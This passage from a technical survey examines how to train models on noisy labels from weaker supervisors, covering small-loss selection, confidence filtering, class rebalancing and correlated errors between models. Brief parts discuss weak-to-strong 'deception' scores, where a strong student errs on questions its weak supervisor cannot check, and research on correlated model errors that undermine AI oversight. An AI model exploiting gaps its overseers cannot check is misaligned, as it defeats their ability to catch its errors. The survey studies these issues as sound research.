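| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the models lost less than four points. Llama-2-7B scored higher with 30% flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Small-loss selection therefore has little to add at moderate levels of random error, the kind of error it should handle best. The paper also cites earlier work in which BERT handled artificial errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the input.

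When label errors are realistic, the loss may not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones at all. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) found that in smaller language models, the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped throughout training. The average loss also fell during training, so a fixed loss threshold would accept more labels over time. Setting the share of labels to keep instead, as co-teaching does, prevents this but doesn't reduce the overlap.

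Burns and colleagues tried a related kind of reweighting on strong students, the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\ell=\frac{1-q^{\gamma}}{\gamma}.$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $q^\gamma$, where $q$ is the student's probability for the weak label, so a label gets less weight if the student assigns it a low probability. With $\gamma=0.7$, a label with a probability of 0.95 keeps 96% of its weight, and one with a probability of 0.10 keeps 20%. The loss did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy in a preliminary experiment without much tuning.

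In reinforcement learning, small-loss selection can do serious damage. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answers as labels. GRPO gives attempt $k$ at a problem an advantage of

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if the attempt matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If two of eight attempts match, they get an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If none match, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

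A wrong label therefore does active harm only if the model sometimes produces that wrong answer. Yang and colleagues tested both cases by replacing labels either with the model's own wrong answers ("active" errors) or with strings it would almost never produce ("inactive" errors). The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model averaged 24.8.

| Training method | Active errors | Inactive errors |
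|---|---|---|
| All labels | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| Random selection | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Replacing doubtful labels | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Small-loss selection was worse than random selection in both cases. With active errors, it left the model almost seven points below its score before training. Yang and colleagues explain that a low loss in GRPO often means that all the attempts got the same reward, so the model learns little from the selected problems. This would explain a lack of improvement but not the drop, so some of the selected wrong labels may have harmed the model.

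The best method in the table also relies on early learning, but it corrects labels instead of dropping them. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose about equally fast on problems with wrong labels and problems with correct ones, passing 60% on both. The method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent during training and was also the most common one earlier. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. But when 90% of the labels were active errors, the model scored only 25.1 with this correction, about the same as with no training.

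Co-teaching can work on labels from another model when the students start from scratch. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had a large vision-language model draw boxes around objects in driving images, then trained two small detectors on them. Each detector's losses on individual boxes determined which ones the other ignored, so one bad box didn't remove a whole image. On the KITTI dataset, a detector trained on the raw labels scored 31.1 out of 100. Co-teaching raised the score to 46.6, and adding gold labels for 10% of the data raised it to 58.0. These students were smaller than their teacher and started from random weights, so they had to learn the task from the labels. They may also have been less able than a strong student to reproduce the teacher's errors.

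Other methods don't rely on a single loss value. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two classifiers on a language model's labels and keeps every label, weighting each by how its example behaved during training. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (Zou and Xia, 2026) selects labels by how well an input's internal representation matches those of the other examples in its class. This method doesn't need a threshold or an estimate of the error rate, but its theory again assumes that errors depend only on the true class. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes SiDyP, which refines a language model's labels using the labels of similar examples and improved a BERT classifier by about seven points on average.

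### The auxiliary confidence loss

In the second row of the disagreement table, the student is right in 69% of the cases where it disagrees with the weak label. Dropping the label wastes that information, since the student's own answer would be a better training target. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses both answers:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

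Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's probability of yes, $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's current answer converted to 1 or 0. This is the same as training the student on a single mixed target, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$.

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student assigns it 0.1, so the student currently answers "no".

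| $\alpha$ | Mixed target for yes | Push towards yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Once $\alpha$ passes 0.375, the target falls below 0.5, and this weak label can no longer change the student's answer by itself. With a maximum $\alpha$ of 0.75, that happens after 10% of training. For a weak label with a probability of 1, it happens after about 13%. From then on, the student's answer changes only because of what it learns from other examples.

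The method therefore depends on what the student learns in roughly the first tenth of training. If the student already shares the supervisor's mistake by then, the confidence loss makes it more confident in the mistake. When Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into each question, PGR with the confidence loss averaged 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary questions.

On the ordinary questions, the loss made students copy fewer of the supervisor's errors, and stopping training at the best point according to gold labels would have added only about 5 points of PGR instead of 15. But for smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than naive training. The rule that half of each batch must be yes had little effect for most model pairs and datasets, so the gain came mainly from the student's own answers. The rule mattered in a few cases, and it is practical only for tasks with few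 possible answers.

### EleutherAI's tests on 21 datasets

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss and several kinds of filter with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. With $\alpha=0.5$, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. The probability of at least 16 wins by chance is only about 1.3%, but tests that also accounted for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, too high to be convincing. The loss may therefore usually give a small benefit but occasionally do larger harm.

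Two other losses did no better. One used the student's probabilities instead of its firm answers, which in effect penalizes low-confidence predictions. The other trained only on examples where the student's confidence was low, with the cut-off at the median confidence of the weak labels. This removes labels that contradict the student's confident predictions, as small-loss selection does, but also labels that agree with them.

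The filters used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the weak labels from the student's internal activations before fine-tuning. A simple probe can't memorise thousands of individual errors, so strong disagreement between the probe and a label might reveal a mistake. EleutherAI tried three versions:

- a logistic regression;
- a vote among the 50 examples with the most similar activations;
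- TopoFilter, an existing method that also uses similar examples.

Each filter dropped the 10% of labels with the strongest disagreement, except on seven datasets where the first step of TopoFilter removed more than that. All three filters did worse than naive training overall, although the probe methods helped on some datasets.

By the earlier signal calculation, dropping 10% of the labels from a pool that is 80% accurate should help if fewer than about 65% of the dropped labels are correct. The probes may therefore have flagged mostly correct labels, or the dropped examples may have been unusually useful, for instance because they were hard. The calculation assumes random errors and a simple student, so it can't show which explanation is right.

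Replacing labels didn't help consistently either. EleutherAI trained students on the probes' predictions, and separately used a trained student to relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, doing this twice. EleutherAI suggests that naive training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The results may not apply to larger students, since Burns and colleagues also found that the confidence loss had little effect with models of about these sizes.

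## What does confidence filtering do to the balance of classes?

A confidence filter usually applies the same threshold to all classes. If the supervisor is less confident about one class, the filter removes more of that class's labels, and a student trained on few examples of a class tends to predict it too rarely. In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), for example, a classifier of politicians' tweets had a mean confidence of 0.94 on the largest class and 0.87 on another. A threshold of 0.9 would probably keep most of the largest class and drop much of the other.

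Filtering often shrinks rare classes. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025), which trains a language model to recognise what speakers in recorded conversations intend, lowers the threshold for rare classes because predictions of those classes seldom pass a fixed one. A class can also shrink because it is easily confused with others. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, had the pretrained vision model CLIP label 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes. One class got more than 3,500 labels, about three times its true number, while classes that resembled several others got very few. Raising the threshold made the imbalance worse, and at 0.95 more than 60 classes had no labels left.

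Confident pseudo-labels can be highly accurate and still favour some classes. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a classifier on a few gold-labelled photographs of clouds, then added its most confident pseudo-labels. These were 94.6% to 97.7% accurate but favoured the easier types of sky, and adding them gave no large or consistent gain. The classifier was unsure about both the rarest type, mixed skies (348 of 10,000 training images), and the most common, storm and rain clouds (3,003).

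### Correcting the balance

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 documents, 880 as negative and 120 as positive. A filter keeps 80% of the negative labels and 30% of the positive ones, which leaves 704 negatives and 36 positives. Positives fall from 12% of the labels to about 4.9%.

If the filter keeps the same share of a class whatever the input, the effect on the student is easy to calculate. Let $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_0 = 0.8$ be the retention rates for positive and negative labels. For any input $x$, the odds of a positive label in the filtered data are

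$$\frac{P(1\mid x,\text{kept})}{P(0\mid x,\text{kept})}=\frac{r_1}{r_0}\cdot\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}.$$

A classifier's logit for the positive class is the logarithm of these odds, so filtering lowers it by $\ln(r_0/r_1)=\ln(0.8/0.3)\approx 0.98$ for every input. Adding 0.98 to the student's positive logit after training reverses this shift. Without the correction, the student assigns a probability of 0.27 to a document whose correct probability is 0.50, and it predicts "positive" only when the correct probability is above 0.73.

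Correcting the logit also avoids weighting each surviving positive label by $0.8/0.3\approx2.67$, which would make 36 labels count as much as 96.

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives a general version, known as logit adjustment, from Bayes' rule. Subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit gives the logits for equally common classes. Adding the logarithms of other frequencies then adapts the logits to those frequencies. The label counts may not be the best frequencies to subtract, because a trained model can favour some classes more than the counts imply. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead uses the average of the model's predictions, which improved existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 points in 12 tests.

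### Why one correction may not fit every input

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and testing. A confidence filter probably breaks this assumption, because the supervisor's confidence depends on the input.

Suppose 60 of the 120 positive documents are obvious and 60 are subtle. The filter keeps 33 of the obvious ones and 3 of the subtle ones, which is still 30% overall. If it keeps 80% of the negatives that resemble each kind, the right correction is $\ln(0.8/0.55)\approx0.37$ for obvious documents and $\ln(0.8/0.05)\approx2.77$ for subtle ones. Adding the overall correction of 0.98 to both makes the student label obvious-looking documents positive too often and subtle ones still not often enough. Three subtle examples may also be too few to learn from, whatever the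 correction.

Sometimes no correction is needed. If a filter drops all long documents, and most positives are long, positives become rarer in the training set. But the chance that a given short document is positive hasn't changed, so adding the 0.98 correction would only create false positives. A developer can check whether a correction is needed without gold labels by having the student label the unfiltered pool. If the student labels about 12% of the documents positive, as the supervisor did, the filter hasn't changed the overall balance of the student's answers.

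### The supervisor's own imbalance

The correction restores the supervisor's positive rate of 12%, which may be wrong. If 20% of the documents are actually positive, the positive logit must increase by a further 0.61, the difference between the log odds of 20% and 12%. A developer can measure the filter's effect by counting weak labels before and after filtering, but measuring the error in the supervisor's rate requires gold labels or outside knowledge of the class frequencies.

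In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) measured this second kind of imbalance with FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The model recognised 98.5% of the test images in the most common class but only 8.4% of those in the rarest. Yet when it assigned an image to the rarest class, it was right 97.7% of the time. Labels this accurate are worth keeping even at low confidence. But lowering the threshold for the rarest class can't recover the rare images the model missed, because it gave them the labels of other classes.

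### Quotas and separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to keep the same percentage of labels from each class. In the example, keeping 74% of each gives 651 negatives and 89 positives, still 740 in total. This requires no gold labels, but it assumes the supervisor's 12% positive rate is correct, and the lower threshold for positives lets in more doubtful positive labels.

Gui and colleagues instead set quotas from the true class frequencies, which they assume the developer knows. Strict quotas can waste a lot of data. If 20% of the documents should be positive and only 36 positive labels are usable, the quota allows 144 negatives and discards the other 560. Gui and colleagues therefore compromise between strict quotas and keeping every usable label. Their method ranks losses within each class, which raised purity from 92.0% to 95.0% when 40% of the labels in some classes were wrong and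 the other classes had no errors. Ranking this way made almost no difference when errors were spread evenly over the classes.

FlexMatch and FreeMatch adapt their class thresholds to the model's own predictions, but several newer methods use a small gold-labelled set. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a rule for object detection that lowers a class's threshold if the class is rarer among the pseudo-labels than among the gold labels, and raises the threshold if the class is more common. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) combines a similar rule with lower thresholds for classes that are difficult for the model. In image segmentation, recall on the rare classes was 76.3% using class frequency alone, 77.1% using difficulty alone and 86.4% using both.

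*ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for outlining organs in abdominal scans, uses gold labels to check how often the model is right at each confidence level. It then chooses a threshold for each organ that balances the accuracy of the kept labels against their number, without trying to match class frequencies. The method assumes that the model is as accurate at a given confidence level on new scans as on gold-labelled ones.

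### Distribution alignment and CReST

Distribution alignment corrects the labeller's probabilities before they become labels, so it can recover positives that the labeller would have missed. If $q$ is the predicted probability of a class, $\tilde p$ its average predicted probability over the pool and $p$ its frequency among the gold labels, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde q \propto q\,\frac{p}{\tilde p},$$

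rescaled so that the classes add up to one. With an average prediction of 12% and a gold frequency of 20%, a document with a probability of 0.40 moves to 0.55, and its label changes from negative to positive. This is the same 0.61 shift in the logit as before. It assumes that the gold-labelled set and the pool have the same class frequencies, so a gold-labelled set with an unusual mix of classes would make the labels worse.

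CReST makes the same assumption but changes which pseudo-labels to keep. It trains a model, adds a selection of its pseudo-labels to the gold-labelled set, and repeats the process with a new model. With $L$ classes ordered from most to least common and $N_l$ gold labels in class $l$, it keeps a share of the pseudo-labels in that class equal to

$$\mu_l=\left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

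The rarest class keeps all its pseudo-labels. With an imbalance of 100 to 1 and $\alpha=1/3$, the most common class keeps its most confident 22%. CReST+ adds distribution alignment, with target frequencies that become more equal each round. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three levels of imbalance, with gold labels for 10% of the images.

| Method | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
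| FixMatch | 80.1 | 67.3 | 59.7 |
| With distribution alignment | 80.2 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| With logit adjustment | 83.2 | 70.4 | 62.4 |
| With CReST | 83.2 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| With CReST+ | 84.2 | 78.1 | 67.7 |
| With CReST+ and logit adjustment | 85.6 | 81.2 | 71.9 |

These gains depend on a test set with equal numbers of each class, which rewards rebalancing. In one run with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, CReST+ raised recall on the rarest class from 7.2% to 70.8% and lowered it on the most common class from 98.7% to 93.8%. Wei and colleagues also report each class's recall on the unlabelled pool, where the common classes dominate. Weighting those figures by class size gives an overall accuracy of 92.0% for FixMatch, 92.4% for CReST and 89.3% for CReST+. CReST+ found far more of the rare images but made more mistakes in total, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much the rare classes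 matter.

Rebalancing can also overcorrect. With $\alpha=1$, recall on the rarest class kept rising after the tenth round, from 55.0% to 71.1%. But recall fell on seven of the other nine classes, and accuracy on the balanced test set dropped by 3 points.

### Debiased pseudo-labels

Wang and colleagues keep a running average $\hat p$ of the model's class probabilities and subtract $\lambda\log\hat p$ from the logits before choosing each pseudo-label. A matching change to the training loss makes the model raise its scores for the classes it rarely predicts. They say the method needs no knowledge of the true class frequencies, but it always favours the classes the model predicts less often, so it pushes the labels towards equal frequencies. If 12% is the right share of positives, the method will produce too many positive labels.

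ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so it was right to push the predictions toward balance there. CLIP scored 59.6% without further training. A student trained with FixMatch on CLIP's confident labels scored only 55.7%, while one trained with debiasing reached 68.3%. In a separate sweep with debiasing, accuracy rose from 55.9% at a threshold of 0.2 to 67.7% at 0.9 and 0.95, so a strict threshold worked well when the method also corrected the imbalance.

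The method doesn't need the gold-labelled set and the pool to have the same class frequencies. When the gold labels were imbalanced but the pool was balanced, it raised FixMatch's accuracy from 72.1% to 83.5%. Distribution alignment would have used the wrong target frequencies in this case.

### A balanced prior in weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues applied their confidence filter separately within each class, so it added little or no imbalance of its own. Imbalance therefore probably doesn't explain why the filter stopped helping as the weak labels got better.

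The auxiliary confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues makes a stronger assumption, that yes and no are equally common, because it requires half of each batch to be yes. This rule had a small or neutral effect in most cases, but they had already balanced the data by randomly dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 would often have split the batches about equally anyway, so the small effect is weak evidence about how the rule would affect imbalanced tasks.

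On an imbalanced task, the rule could do harm. If the correct answer is yes for 12% of examples, a batch of 32 has about four yes examples, but the rule assigns yes to 16, so at least 12 of those labels are wrong. If the supervisor gives one of these mislabelled examples a 0.1 probability of yes, and the student's answer has its maximum weight of 0.75, the mixed training target is $0.25\times0.1+0.75\times1=0.775$. This trains the student towards yes, even though both models may have given yes a low probability.

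Burns and colleagues advise computing the split from the weak model's predictions if the classes aren't balanced. This avoids the worst errors but copies the imbalance in those predictions. If the weak model put 12% of examples in a class whose true share was 20%, the student would be trained toward 12%.

### Can co-teaching discard the wrong class?

Small-loss selection can also distort the balance of classes, because losses in different classes aren't directly comparable. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* raises this problem for telescope images. The training set combines artificial supernovae, correctly labelled "real", with survey detections, all labelled "bogus" although some are real. Ordinary co-teaching drops the examples with the highest losses across the whole batch, so it could discard correctly labelled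 faint supernovae and keep real events mislabelled as bogus. The researchers therefore gave each class its own forget rate and selected examples within each class.

The table gives accuracy after they deliberately added real-looking events to the bogus class.

| Wrong labels in the bogus class | Naive training | Co-teaching, whole batch | Co-teaching, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86.6 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
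| 25% | 84.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| 35% | 81.2 | 83.1 | 87.1 |

Selecting class by class helped only at the highest error rate. At 15%, ordinary co-teaching recognised 92.0% of the real supernovae and class-by-class selection recognised 84.3%, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The researchers didn't report which class the discarded examples came from, so the results don't directly show that batch-wide selection discards examples from the wrong class. In most runs, a third version, stochastic co-teaching, ended up rejecting mainly one class.

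Separate forget rates also require estimating each class's error rate, which is harder than estimating one overall rate. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues, 2024) uses separate rates for sewer images, where one image can show several defects and some defects have much less reliable labels than others.

### What is a class when the answer is free text?

All these methods need a short list of possible labels. In multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D form such a list, but they mean something different in each question. Balancing them can correct a supervisor's tendency to choose A, but it doesn't help with subjects on which the supervisor has low confidence. Written solutions and code have no such list, so there is no single logit to which a developer could add a correction such as 0.98.

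A filter can still change the mix of free-form answers. For example, a supervisor might be less confident when it refuses a request than when it complies. The filter would then remove more of the refusals, and the student might learn to comply too often. Similarly, a filter that keeps an answer only when several attempts agree could favour short answers, which match more easily than long ones.

Quotas still work here, because they only require the developer to sort the answers into groups and count them before and after filtering. The groups could be topics, answer lengths, programming languages, or refusals and non-refusals. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and a quota on topics won't show that the filter has removed most of the refusals.

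## What happens when the weak supervisor is confidently wrong?

A confidence filter works only if the supervisor tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the supervisor is confident in a wrong answer, the filter keeps the label, and reweighting gives that label nearly full weight. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question $x$ is yes with probability $\eta(x)$, and random errors flip each label with probability $e$. The weak label $\tilde y$ then satisfies

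$$P(\tilde y=\text{yes}\mid x)-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so the most likely weak label is also the most likely right answer. A student that fits the weak labels as well as possible therefore gives the same answers as one that fits gold labels, though it needs more data, as the earlier signal calculation showed. Naive training still works when errors are random, even if the error rate varies between questions, provided that it stays below one half on every question.

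Systematic errors can break this condition. If the supervisor is wrong more than half the time on a kind of question that the student can recognise, the student fits the labels best by answering those questions wrongly, and more data only increases its confidence in the wrong answers.

### Two supervisors that are both 80% accurate

Suppose two supervisors each label 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong, and a developer keeps the 500 most confident labels from each. Supervisor A usually has low confidence in its wrong labels. Supervisor B gives confident but wrong labels to all 100 questions of one kind, which account for half of its errors.

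| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 500 kept | 25 | 112 |
| Purity before filtering | 80% | 80% |
| Purity after filtering | 95% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy of the dropped labels | 65% | 82.4% |

On the other 900 questions, filtering by B's confidence raises the share of correct labels from 88.9% to 97%, so a developer who checked only those would conclude that the filter works. But it also keeps all 100 labels on the problem questions, so their share of the training data rises from 10% to 20%. A stricter threshold could be worse. If those 100 labels were the most confident, at least half of the top 200 would be wrong.

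The filter also removes the less harmful errors. If B's other mistakes are random, a student with enough data would average them out and reach 90% accuracy without any filter. Filtering can't raise that limit, because the remaining 10% of questions have only wrong labels.

Confidence thresholding might make it harder for the student to correct the supervisor's confident mistakes. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, a student corrects a mistake when it can't fit the wrong label without getting similar inputs wrong too. If the supervisor labelled some of those similar inputs correctly but with low confidence, thresholding removes labels that would have helped the student correct the mistake.

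### Do students really learn the supervisor's mistakes?

Burns and colleagues combined systematic and random errors in an experiment with linear classifiers. They started with a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, then randomly flipped some of its labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

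In tests of language models with artificial labels of equal accuracy, PGR varied widely depending on which questions had the wrong labels. In different tests, the errors fell on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest, those where a student trained on gold labels was least sure, and those where it was most confidently right.

Students also copied mistakes from their real supervisors. After naive training, their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a student agrees with an 80% accurate supervisor on 88% of yes-or-no questions. Both can be right on at most 80% of the questions, so they must share the wrong answer on at least 8%, which is two fifths of the supervisor's errors.

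*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a similar result, that training on a biased supervisor's labels doesn't converge to the right answers however much data there is. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak supervisors.

### Spurious correlations

Spurious correlations, where a feature usually accompanies the right answer without determining it, are a common source of systematic error. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. If nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand in pastures, the supervisor may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert.

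They call the unusual photographs the minority group. Let $m_\ell$ be that group's share of the gold-labelled data used to train the supervisor, $m_u$ its share of the pool that the supervisor labels, and $m_t$ its share of the test data. Their theory covers linear models with plenty of weak labels. If the supervisor and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the extra error due to the correlation is proportional to

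$$\text{supervisor: }(m_t-m_\ell)^2\qquad\qquad\text{student: }(m_u-m_\ell)^2,$$

with the same constant in both cases. Suppose the supervisor trained on data with a 10% minority, and the test data are balanced. Its extra error is then $0.4^2=0.16$ units. A student trained on a pool that also has a 10% minority inherits none of this, while one trained on a balanced pool inherits all of it. Balancing the pool looks like a sensible precaution, but it probably adds more of the photographs that a biased supervisor mislabels.

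The researchers tested this on four image datasets with ten pairs of pretrained vision models, training only the final layer. When the supervisor was biased, a more balanced pool reduced the student's advantage over its supervisor in 32 of 40 cases. A larger minority share in the pool increased that advantage in 36 of 40 cases when the supervisor was trained on balanced data.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the student on the examples in the pool it is most confident about after the first round. The labels still come from the supervisor, but the loss is the generalised cross-entropy described earlier, which gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads models about the type of bird, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by a relative 32% when the supervisor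 was biased.

Selection accounted for most of the accuracy gain in the biased case. Training on the whole pool instead lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The photographs the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and their labels were nearly always right, so confidence behaved as it does for supervisor A. The student did better on the minority group after training on fewer minority examples, so keeping a group in the training data isn't always worthwhile if many of its labels are wrong.

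Liu and colleagues say that the method needs no group labels, but they used some knowledge of the groups. They chose the share of the pool to keep by grid search, and they considered only shares of 60% or less when the supervisor was the biased one. A developer may not know whether the supervisor is the biased one.

### Removing every wrong label may not be enough

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried an idealised version of confidence filtering. They trained students on weak labels to prefer harmless responses and on gold labels to prefer helpful ones. These goals sometimes conflict, so the helpfulness data cause some new mistakes about harmlessness. The paper's "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes on questions the strong model knows but the supervisor doesn't. A model counts as knowing a question if, after training on gold labels, it gives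 the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

The researchers then kept only weak labels where the supervisor had at least 0.75 confidence in the correct answer. This filter requires gold labels and removes every wrong label, but it didn't effectively reduce the score. In a separate test on reward models, they multiplied each example's loss by $|2M-1|$, where $M$ is the supervisor's probability for one of the two responses. If the supervisor is calibrated, this equals $1-2e$, the weight that the signal calculation found to be best, but it didn't help much either.

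The filter let no wrong labels through, so this result doesn't show what confident errors do to a student. The more likely problem is that the filter removes every training question the supervisor can't answer, which is the kind of question the score counts. The helpfulness data may still cover these questions, with no harmlessness labels to balance it. The score is also a ratio, so it can stay the same even if the total number of mistakes falls. It measures only where the mistakes occur, not intent, despite its name.

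### Asking a different model

A second model may be unsure, or disagree, where the supervisor is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did for 12 of 15 model pairs. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers on which a model seemed most certain, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

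This check fails when both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

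With simple classifiers reading the internal activations of 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. The table combines these correlations with invented error rates.

| Second model | Error rates | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
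| Different family | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Independent errors | 20% and 20% | 0 | 4.0% |

Choosing a second model from a different family helps a little, but most of the benefit is lost if that model is slightly less accurate. The measured rates were similar, at 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%).

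Some shared errors can be detected without gold labels because the models contradict themselves. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks just like agreement on the truth. Rewording a question, as Guo and Yang do, can also miss consistent errors, because supervisor B could give the same wrong answer to every version.

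Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially between accurate models.

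### Can the student's disagreement reveal the errors?

The student is itself a different model, so it can act as a check if its mistakes differ from the supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score called CAPA. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent, then

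$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The full version of $\kappa_p$ uses the models' probabilities for each option. With yes-or-no answers without probabilities, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5, and they share a wrong answer on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

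The researchers used the auxiliary confidence loss to train students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. Students gained less from training on tasks where they were more similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects how accurate the two models were to begin with, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

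On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and a gold-trained student got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Dropping the labels it disagreed with would therefore remove most of these errors but miss about 28%. On questions that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained student got wrong, the weakly trained student was right only 42.2% of the time, so the same filter would discard more than half of the supervisor's correct labels on these questions.

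These were new questions. Disagreement on the training labels could reveal less, because a student that has learned the supervisor's errors no longer disagrees with them, as the discussion of small-loss selection showed. A developer could avoid this by leaving one kind of question out of training and comparing the student's answers on it with the weak labels. This might reveal supervisor B's errors, but only if the student already knows enough to answer those questions correctly.

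The check may also weaken as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This correlation across existing models doesn't establish how similar a particular supervisor's and student's mistakes will be.

### Confidence is often a good guide

Confidence can still be useful when the supervisor is sometimes confidently wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved most of their chess students by filtering on the supervisor's plain confidence, and with a trained scorer they came close to gold labels on several tasks. Other researchers have found that simple signals can work well, but they disagree about which ones.

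*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers were correct with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further attempts was a much worse predictor, with AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790, and all three attempts agreed with six of the 17 wrong answers. With so few errors, the exact AUCs are uncertain.

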